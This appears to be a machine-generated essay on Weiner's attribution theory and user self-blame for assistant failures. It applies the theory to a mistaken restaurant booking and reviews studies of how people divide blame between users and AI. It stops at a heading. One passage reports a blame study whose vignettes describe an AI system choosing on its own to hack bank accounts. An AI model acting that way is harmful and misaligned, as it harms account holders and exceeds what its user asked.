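# Weiner's attribution theory, users who blame themselves for an assistant's failures, and the design of explanations

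## Weiner's theory of causes, feelings and blame

Attribution theory is the part of social psychology that studies how people explain events and how their explanations affect what they feel and do. An attribution is a person's belief about what caused an outcome, which may well be false. A pupil who failed because a teacher added up the marks wrongly may still believe the cause was their own stupidity, and that belief will strongly affect whether they study the subject again. Bernard Weiner, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, has worked since the early 1970s on the version of the theory that covers success and failure.

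Something similar can happen to people who use assistants, meaning automated systems that act on a user's request, such as a voice assistant that sets timers or a language-model agent that carries out an errand in several steps. When an assistant gets a task wrong, some users blame themselves, concluding that they asked badly or are no good with such things. Designers can influence this, because many assistants give the user some explanation of why a task went wrong, and such a failure explanation can imply that the fault lies with the user or elsewhere. Weiner's theory is a natural place to start, since it ties each kind of perceived cause to particular feelings, expectations and actions. However, Weiner did not develop it for machines, and its evidence comes mostly from classrooms and from how people judge others who are ill, poor or in need of help.

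For example, a user tells an assistant on a Monday to book a table for two "next Friday", meaning the Friday of that week, but the assistant books the Friday after. The user finds out on arriving at the restaurant with a friend. English speakers use "next Friday" both ways, so the user could, with some justification, blame the request, the assistant, the company that made it, or the language.

### From one dimension to three

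Fritz Heider, whose 1958 book founded the field, held that ordinary people see the result of an action as depending on factors within the person and factors within the environment. Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, starts from this distinction and calls it locus. A cause is internal if it lies in the person who acted and external if it lies anywhere else. For a user, hurried typing is an internal cause, while the weather and the assistant's way of reading dates are both external.

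Causes with the same locus can differ on a second dimension, stability. Weiner and several colleagues argued in 1971 that some internal causes, such as aptitude, are roughly constant, while others, such as effort, vary from one day to the next. External causes divide the same way. A rower may get across a lake because the lake is narrow, which it will still be tomorrow, or because the wind was behind the boat, which may change. Crossing locus with stability gave the group four types of cause: ability (internal, stable), effort (internal, unstable), task difficulty (external, stable) and luck (external, unstable).

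Weiner later found fault with all four entries. Ability can grow with learning, some people regard effort as a fixed trait, someone can make a task easier, and a person may see themselves as naturally lucky. The dimensions still hold, because only where people place each cause on them varies. But we can't tell how a user sees a cause from its name alone. A user who says "I don't know how to talk to this thing" might mean that they are still learning or that they never will.

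The third dimension was added because mood, fatigue and momentary effort are all internal and unstable, yet people can decide to try harder and usually cannot decide to stop being tired. Rosenbaum drew this distinction in 1972 and called it intentionality. Weiner (1979), in *A Theory of Motivation for Some Classroom Experiences*, renamed it controllability because a student who fails for lack of effort did not intend to fail. Similarly, the user did not intend to spend Friday evening on the pavement, but could have typed a date.

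The older and very popular term "locus of control" combines two ideas: where a cause lies and whether the person can control it. Julian Rotter used the term in 1966 to sort people by whether they believe that outcomes depend on themselves or on outside forces. In his scheme, a pupil who attributes a failure to a lack of mathematical aptitude sees the result as under internal control, because skill decided it, even though the pupil can do nothing about aptitude. Weiner therefore uses "locus of causality" for where the cause lies and treats controllability separately. A user who thinks "I typed that carelessly" and a user who thinks "I am bad with technology" both place the cause in themselves, but they differ on whether they could have done anything about it, and that difference affects much of what a designer cares about.

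Weiner's 1985 article tabulates seven studies that bear on whether people themselves think about causes along the three dimensions. Researchers took people's ratings or sortings of causes and looked for underlying dimensions, mostly by statistical means. Locus turned up in at least six of the studies, control (or the closely related dimension of intent) in five, and stability clearly in four. The dimensions are not independent. When the psychologist Craig Anderson had people rate 63 common causes, the three sets of ratings correlated highly. Weiner answers that height and weight also correlate but are still different things. That is a fair point about concepts, but in practice the overlap leaves some combinations of the three dimensions with almost no causes in them.

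Weiner treats a possible fourth dimension, globality, as unproven. Globality would distinguish "I am bad with technology" from "I can't get on with this one calendar". Designers may still want to consider it, because a user would carry the broader belief from one assistant to the next.

### From the outcome to the next action

Weiner arranges these pieces in a sequence that begins with an outcome the person considers good or bad. A bad outcome immediately produces a general feeling, such as frustration or sadness, whatever its cause. The person may then look for the cause. Weiner (2018) holds that people do this mainly after events that are negative and unexpected, and gives the example of a car that fails to start, since nobody asks why a car did start. The person settles on a cause, usually from a short list; for exams and similar tasks, the most common are ability and effort. The person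 also sees the cause as internal or external, lasting or temporary, and controllable or not. These judgments shape what the person expects next time and add more specific feelings to the first one. The expectations and feelings together then drive action.

The 1985 article gives the example of a boy who plays badly in a children's baseball game. He has played badly before, the other children are doing well, and he has practised for hours, so he concludes that he is no good at baseball. That cause is internal, stable and uncontrollable. He expects to fail again, thinks less of himself, feels ashamed and hopeless, and stays at home for the next game. The same sequence applies to software. Suppose a user has struggled with several earlier assistants, while a friend has had no such trouble. The user takes the wrong-week booking as proof of being bad with technology, expects the next request to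 fail too, feels embarrassed in front of the friend, and from then on phones restaurants instead.

Many studies support the link between stability and expectation. Weiner's Expectancy Principle states that how far people revise their expectation of success after an outcome depends on how stable they think its cause is. People who attribute a failure to a lasting cause become more certain that they will fail again, while those who attribute it to a passing cause may expect success as much as before. Rotter had noticed that people revise their expectations more after tasks of skill than after games of chance, and had attributed the difference to locus. Weiner objects that skill is internal and lasting while luck is external and passing, so the comparison cannot show whether locus or stability explains the difference. He grants that no single study is conclusive and relies on the consistency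 of the findings across studies.

One of those studies, by Valerie Folkes in 1984, is close to the case of an assistant. Consumers who blamed a faulty product on a bad company expected more trouble and wanted their money back, while those who blamed a bad shipment expected the next item to be fine and preferred an exchange. Both causes are external, so locus cannot explain the difference.

The stability of a cause affects hope as well as expectation. A lasting cause of failure leads to hopelessness, while a temporary one leaves room for hope even if the person can do nothing about it. Weiner gives the example of someone whose date cancels because of flu, who cannot cure the flu but can still look forward to next week. Similarly, a user who runs into an outage cannot fix it that evening but has no reason to give up on the assistant.

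Locus affects self-esteem. Weiner borrows Kant's observation that everyone at a meal may enjoy the food but only the cook can be proud of it. When people fail, an internal cause lowers their opinion of themselves, whether it was laziness or lack of talent, but an external cause does not.

Controllability determines which unpleasant feeling follows a failure. People feel guilt or regret when they fail because of something in themselves that they could have controlled. If the cause was in them but beyond their control, they feel shame, which in Weiner's usage includes humiliation and embarrassment. If someone else could have controlled the cause, they feel anger at that person. James Averill asked people to describe times they had become angry, and over 85 per cent of the episodes involved either an act they thought voluntary and unjustified or an avoidable accident. People who feel guilty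 tend to return to the task or make amends, while those who feel ashamed tend to withdraw. Excuses rely on these links, as does attributional retraining, which teaches people to attribute their failures to causes they can change.

Some of these links are better supported than others. Weiner warned in 1985 that none of them always holds. People sometimes feel guilty over outcomes they were not responsible for, and sometimes make no effort at something important and feel no guilt. The 2018 review lists the links to guilt, anger and hope as firm, and the link to shame as needing further verification. The best evidence for the whole chain, from belief through feeling to action, comes from research on how people treat others in need. Rudolph and three colleagues, including Weiner, pooled 39 studies with about 8,000 participants. The more control people thought a person had over being in need,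 the less sympathy they felt (a correlation of −0.48) and the more anger (0.52). Sympathy was correlated with helping (0.39), but anger was barely correlated with it (−0.09).

By contrast, Weiner calls the evidence for the chain suggestive in cases where people judge their own failures, as a self-blaming user does. The prediction that such a user will feel ashamed and give up is therefore a sensible hypothesis, but there is rather less evidence for it than a designer might assume from the theory's general standing.

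### The wrong week, sorted by cause

The three dimensions have two ends each, which makes eight combinations. Weiner's 1979 article gave classroom causes for them, such as a teacher's bias or unusual help from others. The table does the same for the restaurant booking. The feelings and actions in it are deduced from Weiner's links, not observed in users.

| What the user believes | Locus | Stability | Who could have controlled it | Predicted feeling | Predicted next action |
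|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I typed that carelessly" | Internal | Unstable | The user | Guilt or regret, with hope | Apologise to the friend; ask again with a date |
| "I never check what I send" | Internal | Stable | The user | Guilt, with little hope | Unclear: guilt favours another try, low expectation favours giving up |
| "I was too tired to think" | Internal | Unstable | Nobody | Some embarrassment, with hope | Ask again when rested |
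| "I am bad with technology" | Internal | Stable | Nobody | Shame and hopelessness | Stop using the assistant; telephone instead |
| "They rushed out a faulty update today" | External | Unstable | The maker | Anger at the maker, with hope | Complain; try again in a few days |
| "They decided it needn't ask me to confirm the date" | External | Stable | The maker | Anger at the maker, with little hope | Complain, or switch to another assistant |
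| "A storm caused an outage and it lost the calendar" | External | Unstable | Nobody | Frustration, perhaps surprise, with hope | Try again later |
| "'Next Friday' means two different things" | External | Stable | Nobody | Frustration; expects the phrase to fail again | Give the date instead |

"I never check what I send" describes a cause that is both stable and controllable, and few causes are both. If users can control a cause, they can change it, so it hardly seems stable. Weiner (2014), in *The Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation*, acknowledges this overlap but offers laziness as an exception, since people may regard it as both lasting and controllable. Habitual failure to check is a similar exception. It also makes the user's next action hard to predict, because guilt encourages another attempt while low expectation of success discourages one, and Weiner's sequence does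 not specify their relative weights.

External causes that somebody could have controlled raise another difficulty, because nothing external is controllable from the user's viewpoint. An early study of the causes of loneliness found signs of a control dimension mainly among the internal causes, and in 1979 Weiner left open whether an external cause can be controllable at all. He wrote that the answer depends on whose viewpoint counts and how far back one follows the chain of causes. For example, a pupil can't control a teacher's bias, but the teacher can. By 2018 his rule was to specify every time whether the cause is controllable by the person who failed or by others.

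With an assistant, even "others" is too vague. "External" covers the assistant, the company that made it, perhaps a clerk at the restaurant, and circumstances such as a storm. Calling the wrong booking "external and controllable" predicts anger but doesn't identify its target, so any use of "controllable" has to specify which agent could have controlled the cause.

A lost connection may have moved the booking by a week because the maker lets the assistant guess when it cannot reach the calendar. A user who learns this can attribute the error to the maker's decision instead of the storm. Likewise, nobody chose the ambiguity of "next Friday", but the assistant picks one meaning without asking because somebody designed it that way. Tracing the cause one step further back can therefore turn a user's frustration into anger, although the booking went wrong in exactly the same way. It also makes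 the last two rows of the table hard to keep apart, since almost any circumstance that makes software fail is one its maker might have planned for.

### Cause, responsibility and blame

A user who says "It was the assistant's fault" may mean only that the error arose there. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) distinguish explaining a bad event, which can be done without blaming anybody, from genuine blame, which needs an agent who caused the event. They write that people "blame people, not physics". Shaver (1985), in the chapter *The Attribution of Causality*, likewise holds that blame can follow only if the cause reflects human agency. *Attributions of Responsibility*, another chapter of the same book, confines responsibility to events that involve persons. On this view, an assistant can cause a wrong booking, but only its maker or its user can be to blame for it.

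Shaver wrote about people judging other people, long before machines could take restaurant bookings in plain English. Some users may well treat an assistant that converses and plans as though it could have chosen better. Since attributions are beliefs, the user's own view would shape their anger, even if a philosopher might find that view confused.

Causing something is also different from deserving blame for it. *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) summarises Shaver's account, in which an observer first decides who caused the harm, then whether that person acted knowingly and voluntarily, and assigns blame only after ruling out acceptable excuses and justifications. In the restaurant case, the user's words certainly helped to cause the error, but the user's responsibility for it depends on whether they knew, or should have known, that the phrase was ambiguous. Even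 if they were responsible, they might have an acceptable excuse, for instance that the same phrase had worked a dozen times before.

People seem to distinguish partly between control, responsibility and blame. In *Attributions for Serious Illness* (Mantler, Schellenberg and Page, 2003), 222 Canadian students read about a man called William who had AIDS or lung cancer. They rated how far he had controlled the cause of his illness, how responsible he was for it and how much he was to blame, each on a scale from 4 to 28. The average rating was 14.68 for control, 12.80 for responsibility and 10.28 for blame. The three ratings were closely correlated (0.80 to 0.88), but only blame was still associated with anger and lack of sympathy when the researchers held the other two constant. A model that ran from control through responsibility to blame fitted the data better than any other order, though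 the students' prior social attitudes also explained some of their reactions. Users of an assistant will probably also give different answers to "Did you cause this?", "Were you responsible?" and "Were you to blame?"

Alicke doubts that observers work through the steps in order. In his account, something about the event or the person displeases them, and they then weigh the evidence about control in a way that justifies the blame they already feel. He is describing people who judge others, but users with a low opinion of their own skill might well judge themselves the same way and take an ordinary phrase as the proof of incompetence they expected.

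### Blaming the act and blaming the self

Weiner notes that observers do not typically blame someone for a failure the person could not have prevented, so "I am bad with technology" roughly works as an excuse between people. But people are often harder on themselves. Portmore, in *A Comprehensive Account of Blame*, points out that they blame themselves even for failings that are not moral, such as poor athletic performance. Self-blame must therefore be defined more broadly than blame between people. It is a user's belief that something in the user caused the failure, whether a changeable act or a lasting trait.

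Janoff-Bulman (1978), in *Self-blame in Rape Victims*, a report on a survey of rape crisis centres, named two kinds of self-blame. In behavioural self-blame, people blame something they did, while in characterological self-blame they blame the kind of person they take themselves to be. Glinder and Compas (1999) give "I blame myself for being the person I am" as a sample statement of the second kind. The hypothesis is that characterological self-blame does more damage because people feel helpless when they believe that nothing they do will change the stable parts of themselves. Behavioural self-blame can preserve a feeling of control, since people can act differently another time.

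Janoff-Bulman's distinction between behavioural and characterological self-blame closely matches the one between guilt and shame. In his 2014 article, Weiner describes guilt as following from a behavioural cause, such as "I typed that carelessly", and shame from a characterological one, such as "I am bad with technology". But he complains in the 2018 review that Janoff-Bulman's pair mixes stability with control. The booking example supports him, because some explanations a user might give don't fit either category. "I was too tired to think" names no trait but describes something beyond the user's control, while "I never check what I send" sounds like a trait but is a habit the user could change right away.

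Research on serious harms gives the distinction some support. *Linking alcohol-involved sexual assault to negative emotional outcomes* found that characterological self-blame statistically accounted for the link between such assaults and the severity of depressive symptoms, but not for the links with post-traumatic stress or general anxiety. Behavioural self-blame accounted for none of the three. *Perceived modifiability of self-blame attributions for negative life events*, a small thesis, complicates this distinction. Its 62 participants described a recent bad event, and they saw both their character and their behaviour as changeable. Those who saw the causes as more changeable also reported better coping and less severe depression. If that is right, it is more useful to find out whether users think they can change, and whether they say "I did" or "I am" is only a rough guide to that. A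 missed dinner is also far less serious than an assault, so the size of these effects should not be assumed to carry over to it.

### Where the theory starts

Weiner's theory starts after the user has picked a cause. It does not cover how people pick one, as Weiner has acknowledged for decades. The 1979 article leaves the process out to make room for its consequences, the 1985 article passes over it again, and the 2018 review sets the "informational antecedents" of causal beliefs aside for separate treatment. The 1985 article does mention that the baseball player draws on his past record and his team-mates' performance to reach his conclusion, but the detailed rules come from other people, above all Harold Kelley, whose covariation rule has observers look for whatever is present when an outcome occurs and absent when it does not. Weiner's theory can therefore predict, with varying confidence,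 what a user who thinks "I am bad with technology" will feel and do next, but not which of two users outside the same restaurant with the same wrong booking will think it.

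## When users blame themselves and when they blame the assistant

Kelley's covariation rule, which he published in 1967 and developed over the next six years, offers a way to tell those two users apart. Under the rule, people find the cause of an outcome by considering its consensus, distinctiveness and consistency. The usual example, from a 1972 study by McArthur, is a man called John who laughs at a comedian. Consensus is whether other people laugh at this comedian too, distinctiveness is whether John laughs only at this comedian or at comedians generally, and consistency is whether he laughs at this one every time. If only John laughs, and he laughs at all comedians and at this one every time, people conclude that the cause is something about John. If everyone laughs, and John dislikes most comedians but always laughs at this one, they conclude that the cause is something about the comedian.

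When an assistant fails at a task, a designer could ask the user about each of the comparisons. Does the assistant fail for other people? Does this user have trouble elsewhere? Does the assistant fail every time? The table shows how three users could reach different conclusions about the same wrong booking.

| Other people | Other technology | Earlier bookings | Cause predicted by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
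| "It works for all my friends" | "I can't work the new television either" | "It always gets them wrong" | The user |
| "It did that to my friend as well" | "Everything else I use is fine" | "It always gets them wrong" | The assistant |
| "It did that to several people today" | "My other apps failed today too" | "It was always right before" | Circumstances, such as an outage |

The distinctiveness of a failed booking depends on what the user compares it with. If the assistant sets timers and sends messages without trouble, the failure is specific to bookings, and the user has reason to suspect how the assistant handles dates. If the user also struggles with the television and the self-service till, the obvious common factor is the user. Both comparisons are reasonable, and they can lead the same person to opposite conclusions about who is to blame.

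The rule covers two of Weiner's three dimensions, locus and stability. Low consensus and low distinctiveness make a cause look internal, and high consistency makes it look lasting. None of the comparisons shows whether the user could have controlled the cause. The same evidence fits both "I never check what I send" and "I am bad with technology", but Weiner's theory predicts guilt after the first and shame after the second.

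### An assistant that works for everyone else

Suppose an assistant gets a user's booking wrong for the third time in a year. A friend has the same assistant and has never mentioned a problem. Colleagues talk about the errands it runs for them, and the advertisements show it working. The user also needed help to set up a new phone. Everything this user knows suggests that the failures come from something lasting about the user.

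The reasoning is sound, but users base it on poor evidence. People mostly use assistants alone, and someone who is embarrassed by a failure has little reason to mention it. As a result, users know about their own failures but hear mainly about other people's successes.

Even honest answers from a few friends wouldn't help much. If the assistant gets one booking in ten wrong, whoever is asking, and one error doesn't make another more likely, the chance that five friends' last bookings all went well is 0.9 to the power of five, or about 59 per cent. So more often than not, a user with a wrong booking who asks five friends will find that the assistant worked for all of them, although it is equally unreliable for all six people. The user would have to ask 22 friends before the chance of hearing only good news fell below one in ten.

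If Kelley is right, a user's belief about other people's results is among the most useful things a designer can find out. It is also one of the few beliefs a maker can check, since the maker knows roughly how often the assistant fails and the user does not. However, this prediction comes from a general theory of how people explain events, and it assumes someone who weighs evidence without caring about the answer. Malle objected in 1999 that the rule leaves out people's wish to think well of themselves and the difference between explaining one's own behaviour and someone else's, both of which matter a good deal here.

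### Do users protect themselves?

The self-serving bias is the tendency to credit oneself for success and to blame something else for failure. For example, a student might credit their ability for passing an exam but blame unfair questions for failing one. If users showed the same bias with assistants, they would rarely blame themselves for an assistant's failures, and designers would not need to worry about self-blame.

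Early writers on computing expected people to blame computers for their own mistakes. Serenko and Cocosila (2004), in *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users*, cited Moon and Nass (1998), among others, for this view, then tested it on the Office Assistants, the animated characters that offered help in Microsoft Office. Thirty university students read four short scenarios. In two, a user looked something up in the help menu through the character, once successfully and once not. In the other two, the character offered an unrequested tip that was either useful or unsuitable. The students named the cause and rated how far it lay in the person or elsewhere.

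The students did not show a self-serving bias. When the search in the help menu succeeded, 48 per cent of the causes they named were the user's own abilities, 37 per cent were the character's good assistance and 15 per cent were the menu. Between success and failure, the ratings shifted by 0.40 points for the help menu and by 0.27 points in the opposite direction for tips. Serenko and Cocosila concluded that people blame themselves when their own search fails and blame the character when it interrupts with a bad tip. That is plausible, but the data hardly support it, because neither shift was statistically significant. With 30 students, the t value would have to be about 2.05 to reach the usual level of significance, and the values were 1.10 and 0.72.

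Serenko's larger experiment, *Are interface agents scapegoats?* (2007), involved 202 users of Microsoft Office. Again, users showed no general self-serving bias, the tendency to credit themselves with good results and blame the character for bad ones. But the more the character acted on its own, the more users blamed it for failures.

In both of these studies, neither the user nor the character did much. Jia, Wu and Sundar set up a more collaborative task in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?* They sent 31 students to find three hidden treasures as fast as possible with a phone app that gave directions, and encouraged them to think of the app as an intelligent teammate. Afterward, the students were told that they had come either first or 68th out of 74 players. The researchers had assigned these results at random, so a difference between winners and losers could not come from how well they had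 played.

Losing had no significant effect on what the students attributed to the app (p = 0.15) or to themselves (p = 0.06). The result for themselves hints at a self-serving bias, and this pattern was clearer among the less sociable students, where winners attributed more to themselves than losers did. But these students also attributed less to the app when they lost, rather than blaming it. Jia and colleagues suggest that the students may have seen the whole partnership as dysfunctional.

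The experiment's questions are also a problem. Students rated the app by whether it "deliberately acted in the given way" and themselves by whether they felt in control of the game. But someone can feel out of control because they read maps badly, and still blame themselves for their poor map reading. So the treasure hunt provides some evidence about who seemed to be in charge, but rather little about blame.

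A small piece of evidence on the other side comes from ordinary washing machines. In *Accountability-Aware Design of Voice User Interfaces for Home Appliances*, Kianzad, Kim and colleagues asked 15 people about real occasions when a machine without smart features had damaged their clothes. Nine had had this experience and "mostly" or "completely" blamed the machine, though they had presumably chosen the programme themselves. But nine people's recollections can't establish a general tendency, and unlike an assistant's users, these people had no wording of their own to blame.

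On this evidence, a designer can't count on the self-serving bias to keep users from blaming themselves. The bias appears in some people and some situations, but the studies that looked for a general one among users of software agents did not find it.

### Taking responsibility beside an AI

The most direct recent evidence suggests that working with an AI can increase the responsibility people take. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member team that processes bank loans, made up of either two people or a person and an AI system. An audit finds the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but nothing in the story indicates which member made it.

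In the third experiment, participants imagined being the person in the team and divided responsibility on a slider, where 50 meant an even split. Those with a human colleague gave themselves 48 points on average, and those with an AI gave themselves 59. The fourth experiment repeated this and added participants who judged a stranger called Jo.

| Who is being judged | Average responsibility with a human colleague | Average responsibility with an AI |
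|---|---|---|
| Oneself | 45.30 | 55.64 |
| Jo | 55.08 | 64.10 |

Both columns show a self-serving gap, with people giving themselves eight to ten points less than they gave Jo for the same mistake. Both rows show the effect of the AI, which added nine or ten points whoever was being judged. Nyilasy and colleagues write that the effect of the AI trumps the self-serving bias, but the figures fit a simpler description in which people are both easier on themselves than on others and harder on a human who works with an AI than on one who works with another human.

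Participants also disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. In the third experiment, answers were much more spread out with an AI (standard deviation 23.90) than with a colleague (14.87). People seem to agree fairly well on how to divide responsibility between two humans, but less well on how to divide it between a human and a machine. The spread matters as much as the average to a designer who wants to know which users will blame themselves.

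These results may not carry over to the restaurant, for several reasons. The participants had not worked with an AI or made a mistake. They rated responsibility, which people in the study by Mantler and colleagues assigned more readily than blame. Unlike someone booking dinner, a bank employee arguably has a professional duty to check what an AI recommends. However, the seriousness of the mistake hardly mattered. In the second experiment, where participants judged an employee, a filing error that caused some overtime had much the same effect as falsified financial information. This is some evidence against Jia and colleagues' suggestion that their losing students had little reason to shift blame because so little was at stake.

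### Unclear requests

A user who has seen only one failure has nothing to compare it with. Kelley thought that people in this position fall back on causal schemas, which are general ideas about how causes combine. In one schema, either of two causes is enough. An athlete may fail a drug test because they cheated or because somebody tricked them into taking the substance, and once we know they cheated, we stop looking for another cause. In another, both causes have to be present, as when we assume that the winner of a marathon is very fit and highly motivated.

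The wrong booking had two necessary causes, the ambiguous phrase and the assistant's guess. A user who sees that both were necessary will blame both the wording and the assistant. But a user who applies the drug-test schema will notice the ambiguous phrase, accept it as a full explanation and never consider the assistant's guess.

Hindsight makes this worse. Stedtler and Leventi (2025) note in *Who is responsible?*, a philosophical paper on robot errors, that people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was, which can lead them to blame victims. Outside the restaurant, the ambiguity seems obvious to the user, but only one meaning came to mind when they typed the request.

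Before their main study, Kianzad and colleagues interviewed 10 people and collected questionnaires from 43 owners of smart appliances. They found that the ambiguity of spoken commands was one factor in who people thought should answer for a failure. They argue that an appliance has to make assumptions when a request is open-ended, so the user hands over some of the accountability. If so, an ambiguous request should shift blame towards the assistant, but the schemas suggest that it will often shift blame towards the user. The main study did not vary ambiguity, so this disagreement remains open.

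### Older users and speakers with an accent

Older people who use voice assistants at home are in much the same position as the user who thinks the assistant works for everyone else. In *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults’ Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang put Amazon smart speakers in the homes of 15 older adults for four weeks. They recorded each exchange and the ten seconds after it, because ordinary usage logs miss what people mutter when something goes wrong. In the last two weeks, participants could also use a version that ran on ChatGPT.

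Most of the errors came from the assistant, which understood too little or captured speech inaccurately. The participants could not fix this simply by rephrasing their requests or gaining experience, partly because of age-related difficulties such as forgetfulness. Mahmood and colleagues also review earlier work in which older adults knew they had to phrase things in a certain way but couldn't remember the commands, sometimes not even the word that wakes the device. After a breakdown they often used trial and error, and some gave up after several attempts.

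When an assistant keeps failing an older user, consistency is high. If the speaker responds at once to a visiting grandchild, consensus looks low. A user who is also forgetting names and appointments can easily see a forgotten command as more of the same, which makes distinctiveness low as well. Kelley's rule therefore predicts lasting self-blame, even though most of the errors start with the assistant. The errors are well documented, but the self-blame is an inference from the rule.

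A speaker whose accent or dialect the assistant recognises poorly may face the same pattern. The assistant understands everyone else in the household but misunderstands this person every day, whatever the task. In the strict sense of covariation, the speaker's voice is the cause, since the failures occur when this person speaks and not when others do.

But the speaker could compare listeners instead of speakers. Friends, shopkeepers and strangers on the telephone all understand this person, and only the assistant does not, which strongly suggests that the assistant is at fault. Someone who knows that other people with the same accent have the same trouble can make a third comparison. Consensus is then high within the group and low outside it, and the natural conclusion is that the maker did not build the assistant for people who speak that way. The prediction for these users therefore depends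 on whom they compare, and a designer shouldn't assume that poor recognition leads to self-blame.

### Skill at prompting, and other people's failures

Many people now believe that the quality of a language model's answer depends on the prompt, the text of the user's request. A user who believes this can attribute any bad answer to how they wrote the prompt, which is an internal cause.

For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people and showed them seven invented conversations in which a chatbot misbehaved. In one, it helped to plan a holiday in Hawaii and recommended a hotel inside a volcano. In another, it told someone who wanted help structuring a paper to embrace disorder. For every conversation, some interviewees faulted the human, often for continuing when they could have stopped. The more experienced users frequently added that the human had prompted badly.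 One said of a person in a conversation that she "did not give clear parameters". Interviewees were least inclined to implicate the user or the programmer when the chatbot gave the writing advice.

These interviewees were judging someone else's conversation, and the self-serving gap in the bank experiments suggests that they would be more lenient about their own. However, an experienced user who fails with a vague prompt would find it hard to ignore a rule they apply to everyone else. If they do blame themselves, it will probably be the milder, behavioural kind of self-blame. A beginner who has heard that results depend on skill but doesn't know what that skill is will be worse off, because they will take a bad answer as evidence that they lack ability.

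Most research on blame and AI asks observers, so the difference between judging oneself and judging others affects much of it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had participants read a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts and rate from 0 to 100 how much the AI and the human user were to blame. Three versions of the story, each read by a little over 50 people, differed in who had decided what.

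| Who chose the goal and the means | Blame on the human | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human told the AI to make money by hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The human told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants blamed whoever chose the means. If the AI chose them, the blame did not depend on whether it had also chosen the goal. When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story, participants saw the human user as less of a cause but did not excuse the AI. In another version, the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking, and participants judged the human more harshly than an AI in the same position.

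These results seem to conflict with those of Nyilasy and colleagues, whose participants put more responsibility on the human. I think the results most likely differ because the participants knew different things.

In the bank stories nobody could tell who had made the mistake, while the hacking stories made the AI's decision clear. This difference may mean that people hold the human responsible by default and shift blame to the machine when they can see a choice it made. A user who gets a wrong booking with no explanation is in the same position as the bank employee.

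### How an assistant's autonomy moves blame

Nyilasy and colleagues explain their results by autonomy. Their participants saw the human as much freer to act than the AI, and this difference statistically accounted for a little under half of the extra responsibility in the second experiment. How much of a mind they saw in the AI did not account for the effect. The researchers measured perceived autonomy without varying it, so its causal role is uncertain, but other work also links autonomy to blame. Stedtler and Leventi describe experiments by Furlough and colleagues in which participants blamed a robot without autonomy about as much as the surroundings, and an autonomous robot almost as much as a human. They also mention a contrary result, in which people attributed more responsibility to partners that seemed to have less agency.

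Kianzad and colleagues tested four degrees of autonomy in a voice-controlled washing machine. Their 15 participants watched videos in which the machine failed to get clothes clean, and imagined being the user. The machine either chose the programme itself, recommended two options, explained several options in detail or carried out the user's command. Participants ranked the machine that followed commands as the least accountable for the dirty clothes. For both easy and difficult washes, they ranked it significantly less accountable than the machine that chose for itself and the one that made recommendations. The rankings of those two did not differ significantly.

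Together with the hacking stories, this hints that blame shifts when the assistant starts to make choices of its own, and that further autonomy adds little. With only 15 participants, though, Kianzad and colleagues could easily have missed a real difference between the more autonomous machines.

Evidence from people who had just used a system is rarer. In *Who gets the fame, who is to blame?*, Christoforakos, Borodkow and Diefenbach had 266 people design a birthday card with an online tool. The more autonomous participants thought the tool was, the more responsibility they gave it for the card (a standardised coefficient of 0.39) and the less they tended to take themselves (a correlation of −0.35). A talking character that guided half of the participants made the tool seem more human but did not change how much responsibility they gave it. Nothing had gone wrong with the cards, so the study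 cannot show that the same holds for failures.

It does show that blaming the assistant and blaming oneself are partly separate. The correlation between the tool's responsibility and the user's own was only −0.30, far from the −1 that would result if people were dividing up a fixed amount. Observers don't divide a fixed amount either. In *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?* (Schoenherr and Thomson, 2024), students assigned responsibility for automation failures to operators, developers and the AI, and their ratings added up to more than 100 per cent. A user can be furious with an assistant and still feel stupid for trusting it with a booking, so designers who want to know whether users blame themselves have to ask about it directly.

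### What predicts self-blame

The table counts people who only imagined themselves in a situation as observers, because they had neither used the assistant nor suffered the failure.

| Predictor | Where blame is likely to go | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The user thinks the assistant works for everyone else | The user | Inferred from theory |
| The user has trouble with other technology too, and the task fails every time | The user, as a lasting trait | Inferred from theory |
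| The task failed instead of succeeding | No consistent shift to the assistant | Measured in users (*Are interface agents scapegoats?*; Jia and colleagues) |
| The assistant acts more on its own | The assistant | Measured in users of Microsoft Office (*Are interface agents scapegoats?*) |
| The user sees the assistant as autonomous | More to the assistant, somewhat less to the user | Measured in users, but for responsibility without a failure (Christoforakos and colleagues) |
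| The user specified exactly what to do | The user | Measured only in observers (Carro and Lagnado; Kianzad and colleagues) |
| Nobody can tell whether the human or the AI made the mistake | More to the human than with a human partner | Measured only in observers (Nyilasy and colleagues) |
| The developer's part is visible | Less to the user | Measured only in observers, for causation (Carro and Lagnado) |
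| The request was ambiguous | The user, if the wording seems a sufficient cause | Inferred from theory |
| The user is older and forgets commands | The user | Inferred from theory; the errors themselves were measured in users (Mahmood and colleagues) |
| The assistant recognises the user's accent poorly | The user when compared with other speakers, the assistant when compared with other listeners | Inferred from theory |
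| The person judging believes that prompting takes skill | Whoever wrote the prompt | Measured only in observers (Banks); inferred for one's own prompts |

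## What self-blame does to feelings, persistence and trust

Two users who blame themselves for the wrong booking may behave differently the next day. According to Weiner's theory, a user who thinks "I phrased it badly" should feel guilty and ask again with a date, while one who thinks "I am no good at this" should feel ashamed and stop asking. A designer who knows only that both users blamed themselves can't tell which one is about to give up on the assistant.

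These predictions can be called the guilt path and the shame path. To test them, researchers would need to ask the same people what they thought had caused a failure, how they felt and what they did next. Most studies of assistants have measured only one or two of these, so the evidence has to be combined across studies.

### Feelings after an assistant's errors

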